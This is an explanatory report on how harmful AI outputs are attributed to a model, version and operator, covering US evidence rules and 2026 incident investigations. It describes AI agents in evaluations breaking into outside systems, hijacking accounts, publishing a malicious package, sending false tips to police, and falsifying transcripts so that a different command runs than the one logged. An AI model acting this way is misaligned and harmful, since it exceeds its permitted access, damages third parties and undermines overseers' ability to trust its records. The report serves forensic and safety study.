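# Attributing harmful outputs to a specific AI system in incident investigations and courts

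## What has to be proved, and to what standard

Attribution means linking a harmful output or action to the AI model, version and operator that produced it. Investigators need it to find out what went wrong and whether it will happen again, and courts need it because a claim must have a defendant. This is difficult because a company that puts an assistant on its website has rarely built the whole system. It usually rents another company's language model, sends requests to it through a software interface called an API, and adds its own instructions and documents. The person reading the answer can't see which model, instructions or documents were used.

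Lawyers, engineers and legislators disagree about where the proof should come from. Some think the records companies already keep and existing evidence rules are enough. Others try to identify the source from statistical traits of the output. Others want the law to require marks and logs in advance, and some would not require the injured person to prove the source at all. All of them need to specify exactly what someone has to prove.

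### Model, version and operator

A model is a trained network defined by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A version is one fixed state of a model, and the company running the model may replace one version with another without changing the product's name. The operator is the person or organisation that set the system to work and controls its instructions. Identifying one of these does not establish the others.

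*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes real cases in which a model's version was hard to establish. Parikh tested 96 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer a model for use, by asking each for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and comparing the answers with profiles of 94 models. In two of three runs, an endpoint that the French developer Mistral had named Mistral Small 3.2 gave answers closest to those of a later Mistral release. The developer was certain, but Parikh could not tell whether Mistral had put the newer version behind the old name or a short hidden instruction had shifted the old version's answers. Another endpoint, sold as Kimi K2.5, answered like its predecessor, Kimi K2. Other companies' copies of K2.5 did the same once Parikh switched off their reasoning, the working-out that such models write before a reply, so a change of setting can look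 like a change of version.

These tests give no evidence about who the operator was. Thousands of businesses may use the same version at the same time, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) holds that accountability lies with people and treats identifying the model as an intermediate step that may lead investigators to them. In other cases the operator is known but the model is not. Someone who reads a false statement on a bank's website knows the operator at once but may never learn which model was used.

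Legal causation and fault are further, separate questions. Causation is about whether the words brought about the loss or it would have happened anyway, and fault is about whether somebody behaved worse than the law allows. A court could know which version wrote a sentence, and for whom, and still find that nobody had been careless. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a proposal for how to investigate AI systems after an incident, allows for this possibility. Its list of possible causes includes several kinds of attack, as well as a model that works as designed and still produces a harmful output.

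### A screenshot from a lender's website

In a hypothetical case, a lender has an AI assistant on its website. A customer preparing a loan application asks whether the lender accepts accounts from her accountant, whom she names. The assistant falsely replies that he has a conviction for fraud. The customer takes a screenshot, sends it to two friends and finds another accountant. By the time the first accountant hears of this, the lender's software has deleted the chat. Only the screenshot remains, and it shows a logo, a few lines of text and a time, but no model name.

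At least seven layers lie behind that chat window, and no single party sees all of them.

| Layer | Its part in the answer | What its keeper could know |
|---|---|---|
| Lender (the operator) | Runs the website and sets the assistant to work | The customer's session and the chat, if it kept them; the model name on its invoice |
| Reseller | Sells the lender access to a model that another company runs | Which provider received the request, and under what model name |
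| Provider | Runs the model on its computers | The exact version and settings, and the reseller's account; probably not the lender or the customer |
| Developer | Trained the model | How the version tends to behave; nothing about this chat unless it is also the provider |
| Instructions | Text that precedes the customer's question | Each author knows only its own part |
| Retrieved documents | Files or web pages that the lender's software looks up and adds to the question | What they contained that day, if the lender kept a copy |
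| Model router | Software that picks a model for each request | Which model it picked, if it keeps a log |

The false sentence could have entered at several of these points. The lender's software may have retrieved a news report about another man of the same name. The model may have invented the conviction. A stranger may have planted the claim on a web page that the assistant read (prompt injection). Somebody may also have edited the image. In the first three cases, the same model produced the sentence, but who is to blame differs.

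The model named on an invoice may also be wrong. In Parikh's audit, 92 of the 96 endpoints matched the model they claimed to be. One of the others was sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but was running Google's Gemma 4. Llama ranked 91st of 94 candidates as a match for the endpoint's answers, and the number of tokens billed, the word fragments by which providers charge, matched Gemma's exactly. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. Parikh reached these endpoints through OpenRouter, a marketplace that picks a provider for customers who do not choose one. On the day of the audit, four of ten such requests for Llama came back with that endpoint's token counts. A lender that relied on the default could therefore have used Llama for one customer and Gemma for the next, while the bill named only Llama.

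In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer well-known models in regions where the developers do not sell them. Of 24 endpoints at three such resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's outputs with those of the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues say that failing the test supports a finding of substitution but does not prove it. Of the 17 resellers they catalogued, 15 were individuals with no verifiable identity, and four had closed by the time of writing. A regulated lender would probably not buy from such resellers knowingly, so Parikh's four mismatches in 96 are a better guide to its position. But the lender's supplier may itself buy from one, and investigators cannot question a reseller that has disappeared.

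Instructions can also come from someone other than the lender. A one-line question that was counted as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o was counted as 1,247 on Grok 4.7. The surplus was the same on every message, which points to a fixed block of added text. Parikh could not read this text or tell whether the developer or OpenRouter had added it.

A single screenshot is very poor evidence of which model produced a response. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for providers that answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. The test needs many responses because no single response reveals the substitution. In 13 of 16 trial settings, it detected substitution in 10% of requests at least 69% of the time. Even a positive result would show only that the provider sometimes swaps models, not whether it did so for this customer.

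### Asking the assistant for its name

Asking the assistant on the lender's website which model it is yields poor evidence. A language model cannot read its own weights. It outputs a name because its training text and current instructions make that name likely.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" through APIs, with no instructions telling the models what they were. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered that they were Claude 2.0, which is made by a third company, Anthropic. The question was leading, but an investigator's might be too. Lehr and colleagues then added a single line of instructions telling GPT-4o which model it was. GPT-4o matched the name GPT to words like "I" and "mine", and the name Gemini to words like "they", in 98% of items on average when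 the line said it was ChatGPT, but in only 6% when the line said it was Gemini. A lender that instructs its assistant to use a house name is using the same mechanism in good faith.

Models differ widely in how often they misidentify themselves. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models and hid the question of identity inside stories, pictures and pretexts. The share of conversations in which a model directly stated a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. It was 61% for Kimi K2.5 and 11% for its successor, K2.6. A plain question would probably produce fewer errors, since these prompts were designed to confuse. The scoring was also strict, because the single AI judge had to count an answer as wrong even if it also included the right name.

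A model that identifies itself as another company's model is not thereby shown to be a copy of it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this confusion in 7 of 27 models. The confused models' outputs differed from those of other models, so the researchers attributed the confusion to hallucination, a model's habit of producing plausible falsehoods, rather than to copying.

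The name a system gives for itself can still add to better evidence. The endpoint that Parikh identified as Gemma gave that name in two of three replies, while two other providers' copies of Llama named Llama and Meta every time. The token counts supported the same identifications. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, treat telephone calls similarly. When there is evidence that the caller dialled a particular person's number, the name given by whoever answered can help to show that it was that person.

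### What the investigator can reach

The companies in the chain hold most of the better evidence, so investigators' conclusions depend on how much of it they can get. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and the process that made it. Grey-box access covers deployment records, such as logs (automatic records of inputs, outputs, times and settings), instructions, retrieved documents and traces of the tools the system used, but not the weights or training data. Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and whatever else an outsider can observe. In practice, investigators often get only part of a category, such as logs without instructions or weights without training data.

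They follow one invented incident through all three. In it, a financial advice firm uses an outside company's AI assistant. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction.

- The provider has the internals. It traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, the material for a later and smaller round of training. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this a high-confidence finding.
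- The firm has the logs. It shows that a suspicious document in its store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its own policy checks ran as configured. Confidence is medium.
- The regulator has transcripts and reported version labels. It builds a substitute model and can show a pattern of harm, but cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in what the model received. Confidence is low, and meanwhile the provider has updated the model.

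These grades are judgements about a made-up case, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a body of real investigations. The grades also concern why the system misbehaved, which is more than attribution in the sense used here. Logs matter more than the ranking suggests for establishing which version answered whom, because weights cannot show that a conversation took place. A provider that had kept every version but deleted its request logs could measure how readily each version invents convictions without being able to identify the one that invented the accountant's. The white-box investigator in the scheme is in a strong position partly because they also get the logs.

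In the lender's case, a provider with full records could find the request by its time and wording and identify the version. If the lender had kept its logs, it could produce the chat, the documents and the name of the model it was paying for, but it would have to trust that the name was accurate. The accountant can only type the question again and may get a different reply, perhaps from a different version. He lacks version attestation, a verifiable and dated record that ties an output to the exact version and configuration that produced it. Without such a record, an outsider has to assume that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

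### What a court has to find

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury hears it at all, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. (In a trial without a jury, the judge does both.) Most facts on which admissibility depends must be proved to the judge by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. Authentication, the showing that an item is what its proponent says it is, requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it so. The drafters' note to the rule on such questions, reprinted in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), gives the example of a letter that seems to come from Y, which is worth nothing as an admission by Y unless Y wrote or authorised it. The note would leave such questions largely to the jury, because its role would otherwise be greatly reduced.

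A great deal depends on what the proponent says the item is. *What Authentication Requires* (Johnson, 2025) separates the facts that a proponent must support from how he supports them. The customer's testimony will probably be enough if the accountant offers the screenshot as a picture of what appeared on the lender's website, but it cannot help him if he offers the screenshot as the output of a particular version of a model.

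A party may still be able to prove what a chat said if the original is lost. Federal courts ordinarily require the original of a writing to prove its contents, but they accept other evidence, such as a screenshot, if the party offering it did not lose or destroy the original in bad faith. They also accept it if the opposing party controlled the original, knew it would matter and failed to produce it. The jury then decides whether the chat ever existed and whether the screenshot reflects it accurately.

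The lender also cannot simply tell the jury that anyone can fake a screenshot. In *United States v. Peterson*, a 2019 appeal cited by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing tied the demonstration to the messages in the case. The Committee, a body of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a stricter test for items that an opponent can show may be AI fabrications, but in May 2026 it held the draft back for further study.

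Authentication also differs from reliability, and the Committee describes the threshold for authenticity as "significantly lower". The accountant does not need the assistant's sentence to be reliable, because his complaint is that it was false. Reliability matters for the evidence that identifies the source. Suppose the lender's supplier produces a log that reads "Llama 4 Maverick". The log may be authentic, the supplier's own record from that minute, and still be wrong because Gemma was running under that name.

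By the end of a civil trial, the claimant must prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. English courts apply the same standard and call it the balance of probabilities. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which English judges explain to juries as being sure of guilt. Under either standard, a case that depends on several uncertain links is harder to prove than any one of them. If the evidence makes the model 75% likely, the version 75% likely given the model, and the operator 75% likely given both, the whole chain has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, which falls short of the civil standard even though each link meets it.

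Few cases require proof of the whole chain, though. To sue the lender, the accountant has to show that its website displayed the words, that they harmed him and, in most US defamation suits by private persons, that the lender was at least negligent. He doesn't have to identify the model. To sue the developer, he has to identify the model and very likely the version, since a defect in one version may be absent from the next. A prosecutor who charges someone with using an AI agent to commit fraud must prove beyond reasonable doubt who operated the agent, but may have little need to identify the version.

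### Safety investigations

A safety investigation has a different purpose. The usual American example is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* reproduces the Board's regulations, which describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings that have no adverse parties and do not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. CustomsMobile's *Investigative hearings*, a copy of the Board's rules for hearings, gives the goal as finding the "cause or probable cause" of the accident and measures to prevent another.

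The powers differ too. In a lawsuit, each side picks the evidence that helps it and hands over the rest only when the disclosure rules require it. The NTSB brings companies into the investigation for their technical knowledge and has them sign a form that forbids withholding anything relevant. It can remove a company that obstructs the work. An AI investigation along these lines would bring together the lender, the reseller and the provider with all their logs, which a private claimant could hope for only after long litigation. It would also rely on the provider's engineers to explain the provider's system.

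Nobody carries a burden of proof in such an investigation, and investigators can act on a probable cause. If the assistant's mistake probably came from a retrieval tool that confuses people who share a name, they can warn every lender that uses the tool without establishing which version of the model wrote the sentence. The accountant might gain little from that. Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 1154) bars the Board's accident reports from civil suits for damages, although courts admit its investigators' factual reports.

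## How AI incidents of 2026 were traced to their source

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their records and traced an intrusion by AI agents to OpenAI's model testing. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. It had very detailed evidence but initially no suspect, and OpenAI did not know that the models it was testing had reached another company's systems. This is probably the best-documented attribution of an AI incident so far.

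### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a weekend intrusion into part of the company's production systems by an autonomous AI agent system. Staff had used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the sequence, list the credentials (passwords and access keys) the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They had also gone to law enforcement, but they did not know which model the agents ran on. They wrongly suggested that it was either a commercial model that someone had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

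The log consisted mostly of commands, which can look the same whichever model issued them. Most of these agents also ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, so outsiders had no samples of it to compare in a fingerprint test. At best, such a test would have found no good match, and at worst it would have matched the log to the most similar known model.

Hugging Face was also lucky that the agents had left logs on the outside machine they used as a base. Staff recovered some of these logs while stopping the intrusion and matched them to Hugging Face's own platform logs to reconstruct what the agents had done. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Without the recovered logs, staff would have had to work mainly from traces on their own servers. The machine did not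 lead to the operator, because an uninvolved customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had rented it and the agents had taken it over.

The intruder's choice of files was a better clue. The only customer content it opened was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. This suggests that somebody was running a model on those tests, but OpenAI is not the only company that does so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions CyberGym among the tests for its model Claude Mythos 5.

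Schneier thinks the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. On 16 July, nothing Hugging Face had published ruled out that the model came from one.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates its own discovery to 19 July, when a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual account activity in the company's research environment. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym and began stopping such runs within six hours. Tracing the activity seems to have been fairly easy for people with access to the logs. On 27 June, before the intrusion, they had traced another alert to the same test and had let the test continue.

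Nothing yet linked the activity to Hugging Face. The intrusion had ended on 13 July. The agents were now acting against OpenAI's own systems, and this separate behaviour triggered the alert. One run that day used a different internal model, which had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage. An investigator who assumed that the same stolen key meant the same model would have identified the wrong one.

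On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems. It added that its investigation had also turned up the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (the name that identifies a machine on a network) of an OpenAI server.

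OpenAI concluded that the two incidents were probably one and the same. It was more certain in its public announcement the next day, writing that "we now know" its models had driven the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). The link emerged from an alert about something else, followed by a routine warning about leaked credentials. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the intrusion to OpenAI through the hostname, if someone had recognised it as OpenAI's.

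### What the three matches prove

The replaced credentials are weak evidence by themselves. Hugging Face had replaced the credentials it knew to be affected, but it had also begun replacing others as a precaution, so a replaced credential was not necessarily stolen. Credentials are also easy to copy, and one of OpenAI's agents had found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. If the two that matched came from inside Hugging Face's production systems, they would be much stronger evidence, because few people apart from the intruder could have had them. OpenAI claims only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident.

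The hostname is the only match that identifies OpenAI by name. It belonged to a server that supplied software packages to agents in OpenAI's research environment. But anyone who knows a hostname can write it into a file to mislead investigators, and because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, the hostname could conceivably have got into Hugging Face's records for an innocent reason. The hostname also doesn't show which model was involved, since agents running on several models used that server.

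The Organization 1 account shows that both sets of activity used the same storage place, but not who was using it. The agents had found the account owner's login details, which had leaked onto the public web. If Hugging Face or the police had asked Organization 1 who owned the account, they would have got the name of someone who had nothing to do with the intrusion. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI counted four such accounts, on four outside services, that its models had used during the incident.

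The matches are much stronger evidence together, though they are not fully independent. OpenAI found the credentials inside the Organization 1 account, so a single outsider who had come across the leaked login could explain both the account and the credentials, but not the hostname. For all the matches to be a coincidence, an unrelated intruder would have had to use the same leaked account in the same few days, hold the same credentials and leave behind the name of an OpenAI server. This is very unlikely, and the evidence would comfortably meet the civil standard of proof for the claim that the intrusion came through OpenAI's research environment.

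This evidence would not prove that OpenAI's models were responsible, because a human attacker who had broken into that environment and worked from there could have left the same traces. To rule this out and establish which model did what, someone had to read the records of the test runs, which only OpenAI had.

### Which of OpenAI's models was responsible

The announcement of 21 July named GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI corrected the description, saying that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

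In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the main chain of actions against Hugging Face to this internal model, from the first files read on Hugging Face's servers to the private code repositories. It attributes fewer actions to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One created a repository on Hugging Face's platform, another repeated, on a different server, an action the internal model had already taken, and two others took small amounts of protected data, in one case ten rows of a dataset.

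For the test, OpenAI had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers, which block dangerous cyber activity, and reduced other safeguards to measure what the model could do without them. In this report's terms, the model was the one OpenAI sells, but the system was different. Someone who tried to reproduce the behaviour with the public product would probably get a refusal, and could mistakenly conclude that OpenAI had named the wrong model.

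The model's version was harder to identify than its name. The internal model belonged to a family with several checkpoints, or saved states from different points in training. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family had stopped and that they had locked away the weights. On 29 July they found one more checkpoint, which was getting little use, and shut it down. OpenAI does not say that this checkpoint was involved in the intrusion. But the developer itself needed six more days to find every version in use, so an outsider could hardly have listed them all.

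### How far the independent report confirms this

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices examining its records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. They cannot rule out a small contribution from other models.

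This agrees with OpenAI's division, but OpenAI lists which model did what, while the 95% and 5% are shares of agents. The shares also depend on which agents are counted. About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to coordinate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In the main set of transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for use of the board, 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from Sol, or about 90% and 10%. The list of actions matters more for legal purposes. If somebody sued over the ten protected rows, the relevant agent would be one running on Sol, however few agents did.

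The agreement is also less independent than it looks. OpenAI supplied the transcripts already sorted by model, and Wijk and colleagues could not search its infrastructure. OpenAI had locked away the internal model, so they could not query it to test whether it behaved like the agents in the transcripts. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though they write that, unless noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They confirmed that OpenAI's records support the division, but they still had to trust OpenAI that the records were labeled correctly.

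They checked whether OpenAI had left out relevant agents by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that gaps in the transcripts left them with only a little over 90% of it. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so they reconstructed the times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

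The time at which access ended also links the transcripts to Hugging Face. Hugging Face says it cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, and the transcripts support the conclusion that OpenAI's agents lost access then. Because Hugging Face caused this event and it appears in OpenAI's records, it ties the agents to the intrusion more directly than a shared password does. It also makes it very hard to maintain that a human attacker was working from OpenAI's servers.

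Most worryingly, some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, a little over 7% of the total. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the software they believed would grade their tests, not human investigators. Every case the researchers found was a small and obvious trial, but they point out that better falsifications would have been harder to notice. The researchers also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

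The falsified entries probably do not change the division between the models, because they concern what an agent did, not which model it was running on. They matter more for the list of individual actions, where Hugging Face's logs are valuable as a second record, at least of what happened on its own servers.

Hugging Face could only guess from the logs why the agents acted, and it inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts of the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

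### Incidents that only the developer found

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began on 23 July to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic could identify the model responsible in each run: Claude Opus 4.7 in four runs against one organisation, Claude Mythos 5 in another run, and an unreleased research model in the remaining one.

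The organisations themselves had established much less. Anthropic notified them on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything, whereas Hugging Face had known there was an intruder to look for. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on 30 July.

Noticing an incident would not necessarily have helped much in tracing its source. In the Mythos 5 case, the model published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. The model had registered the account with an email address it had set up itself through a free provider, so an investigator who followed the package back to its author would have found a mailbox that no person had ever opened.

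The developer's search was fast but incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in August, through a much wider search, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The July search had either not covered that run or failed to identify it as an incident. If a company finds an incident in its logs, others can examine the transcript, but if it reports finding nothing, they need to know which records it searched and what it was looking for.

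Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another review, of recent internal tests of unreleased models. The company used automated monitors to look for models that had escaped their test environment or taken advantage of faulty settings. It found that models had used faulty settings, but no case in which this compromised an outside system. This is reassuring about break-ins, but a search for escapes may miss harm that a model does on the internet without breaking into anything.

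For example, on 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its first search, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted false information about a homicide through a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. The police had had the tip since July, marked as spam, but learned only on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, that it came from a model. Fortune reported that month that they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A short false message on a public form looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so without Anthropic's records the police would probably never have known that a model was involved.

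## The view that company records and existing evidence rules are enough

In each of these incidents, investigators identified the model from a developer's own records. Some lawyers consider this the normal way to prove attribution and see no need for new technology or new law. Most people use AI through hosted services, where the model runs on a company's computers. The company has to link each request to an account to bill for it or limit it, and its software usually logs the request, the reply, the time and the model. American courts have been ruling on computer records for decades. A claimant who needs to know what wrote a sentence can therefore get the log from the company and show it to the jury.

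Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, takes a closely related view. She argued in 2020 that courts already have the tools to deal with deepfakes, meaning AI-made recordings or images that pass for real ones, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. Chat logs are easier to deal with in one respect, because the company that ran the chat often has its own copy, while a court may have nothing to compare a suspect video with.

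### Lorraine v. Markel

Lawyers working out how to get electronic records admitted as evidence still start from *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Company*, decided in 2007 by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. The owners of a yacht wanted to enforce an arbitrator's finding that lightning had caused certain damage to it. They and the insurer each asked for judgment without a trial, but neither supported its request with admissible evidence. Judge Paul Grimm denied both requests, let the parties try again, and wrote about 100 pages on how to get electronic records admitted. *Chief U.S. Magistrate Judge Grimm Provides Detailed Analysis of Evidentiary Issues*, a summary of the decision, reports that he did so because he found plenty of cases on how to obtain such records but could find no comprehensive account of how to admit them.

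Grimm reduced the matter to five questions. Is the record relevant? Is it authentic? Is it hearsay, and if so, does an exception apply? Is it an original or an acceptable substitute? Does the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value as proof? A judge could ask the same questions about a chat log today, and authenticity and hearsay would cause most of the difficulty. The requests in *Lorraine* failed because nobody had laid a foundation for admitting the documents, which a short sworn statement is often enough to do.

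### Rules 901 and 902

Rule 901(a) sets the low threshold for authentication described earlier, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has called "a mild one". Rule 901(b) gives examples of proof that meets it, and describes them as "examples only—not a complete list" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Article IX. Authentication and Identification*, 2011). Three of these examples matter most for AI outputs.

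The simplest way to authenticate an item, under Rule 901(b)(1), is to have a witness who knows what it is say so. Under Rule 901(b)(4), a party can rely on distinctive characteristics, such as the item's appearance and contents, together with the circumstances. For example, a letter that mentions something only two people knew probably came from one of them. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the product of a process or system by describing how the system works and showing that it "produces an accurate result".

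All three may require a witness in the courtroom, which can be expensive when the records belong to a company on the other side of the country. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) illustrates this with the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning. Prosecutors wanted to use an archived copy of a WikiLeaks page, and the judge would admit it only if the archive's records custodian travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to testify. Rule 902 avoids such trips by letting a written certificate replace the witness. It has three provisions that suit computer records:

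- Rule 902(11) covers business records, which a company makes routinely at the time of the events and relies on in its work.
- Rule 902(13), in force since December 2017, covers records that an electronic system generates, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results.
- Rule 902(14), which took effect with it, covers copies of data. A technician typically computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and certifies that the hashes of the copy and the original match.

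The 2016 article gives the example of a hacker who floods a company's website with requests. The web server automatically records each connection, including the address it came from. A website expert certifies how the log works and that the exhibit is an accurate copy. The other side receives the certificate and the exhibit before trial, and if it doesn't dispute the process in time, nobody has to testify to authenticity. An AI provider's log of requests to its model is much the same kind of record, with a few more fields for each request.

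A certificate under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) establishes only that a log is authentic, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules points out, so the other side can still object that the log is unreliable.

### Why a chatbot's reply is usually not hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts distrust it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. The federal definition covers only statements by persons, so a timestamp that software adds to a log without human help is not hearsay. The same reasoning applies to a language model's reply. The Committee also considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

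In most harm suits, the hearsay objection would fail anyway. The accountant whom the lender's assistant falsely called a fraudster, for example, offers the statement only to prove that the assistant produced it, not that it is true.

A chat also contains the user's words, which are a person's statements. If a user typed that his doctor had approved a dose, the message is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that the doctor did so, but not if the party offers it only to show what the model was answering.

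The model's name in a log is a harder case because, although software wrote the line, an engineer assigned the name to that set of weights. The log therefore contains a human assertion, and a party who offers it to prove which model ran may need a hearsay exception. The business records exception would usually apply, because providers rely on these names for billing and repairs, but it fails if the opponent shows that the record is untrustworthy. A claimant suing the provider has an easier route, since a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them.

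### How courts have used Rule 901(b)(9)

Parties rarely rely on Rule 901(b)(9), although it looks like the natural rule for AI logs. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay published in the *Texas Law Review* in 2026, searched two legal databases for federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule, and found 19. The courts held the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in 12 and excluded it in seven. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in only two of the 19. More often, the court raised it, or the opponent did to argue that the other side should have used it.

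The evidence was admissible or potentially admissible in ten of the 17 cases where the proponent had not relied on the rule. Thirteen of the 19 opinions mentioned the obvious alternative to the rule, a witness with knowledge. These findings support the view that ordinary rules can handle complicated machines, because nearly all of the cases involved phones, computers, GPS units or similar electronics. Only one involved AI, which had allegedly helped to decrypt and organise a set of messages.

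The sample is small and skewed towards disputes. Courts usually write no opinion when they admit a log on an unchallenged certificate, so seven exclusions out of 19 doesn't show how often courts exclude logs overall.

A more serious problem for this view is that several courts demanded proof of accuracy before accepting a record as authentic. A Louisiana court, following an earlier appeal decision, required proof that Google Earth was reliable before accepting screenshots from it, when the party only had to show that the pictures came from there. A Mississippi court found certificates for a UPS truck's movement data inadequate because they did not address the system's accuracy. In *United States v. Gogic*, the case that involved AI, a New York court refused to approve spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their "origins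 or reliability". The Committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its proposals, has noted that the court was arguably wrong to treat reliability as a question of authenticity.

A provider can meet a demand of this kind by having an engineer describe the logging system, but a user who has only a copy of the log cannot. The legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal 901(b)(9) because it mixes the two questions, and the Committee agrees that the rule is "an odd fit". The essay nevertheless leans towards keeping it for now. If the rule were repealed, some ordinary computer records might reach a jury with no check on their accuracy, because the Committee's draft Rule 707, on the reliability of AI-generated evidence, would not apply to them. A provider's request log is probably such a record, because AI generates the reply in it but not the entry stating which model produced that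 reply.

### One chat as three exhibits

Suppose a man asks a consumer chatbot how much of a medicine he can take. The reply gives a dangerous dose, he takes it, and after a week in hospital he sues the company that runs the chatbot. He could prove what the chatbot said with a screenshot, a chat history downloaded from his account, or the company's log.

He can authenticate the screenshot just by testifying that he typed the question and that this reply appeared. The contents help too, if the reply repeats details of his illness. Had he died, a relative could testify to finding the chat on his phone, and the contents would matter more. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her in her sleep. Police never found the device that had recorded it, but she recognised her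 bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court held that her recognition of these details was enough to authenticate the video.

An image of a chatbot's output, such as a screenshot, can prove which words appeared but rarely which version of the system produced them. In a suit against the company that runs the chatbot, proof of the words may be enough.

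The downloaded history is more complete, and it includes the parts of the conversation that a claimant might prefer to leave out. ChatGPT's exports have also contained a short model label beside each reply, such as "gpt-4o". But the label does not identify the exact version, and anyone can change the file in a text editor. A certified hash shows that nobody altered the file after the technician computed the hash, but not whether someone altered it before. The user also cannot explain how the company's software assembled the file, but he may not have to. In *United States v. Gafford*, one of the 19 cases in the *Texas Law Review* essay, a federal appeals court accepted a woman's testimony about tracking missing mail with an Apple AirTag, although she did not know how the device worked internally.

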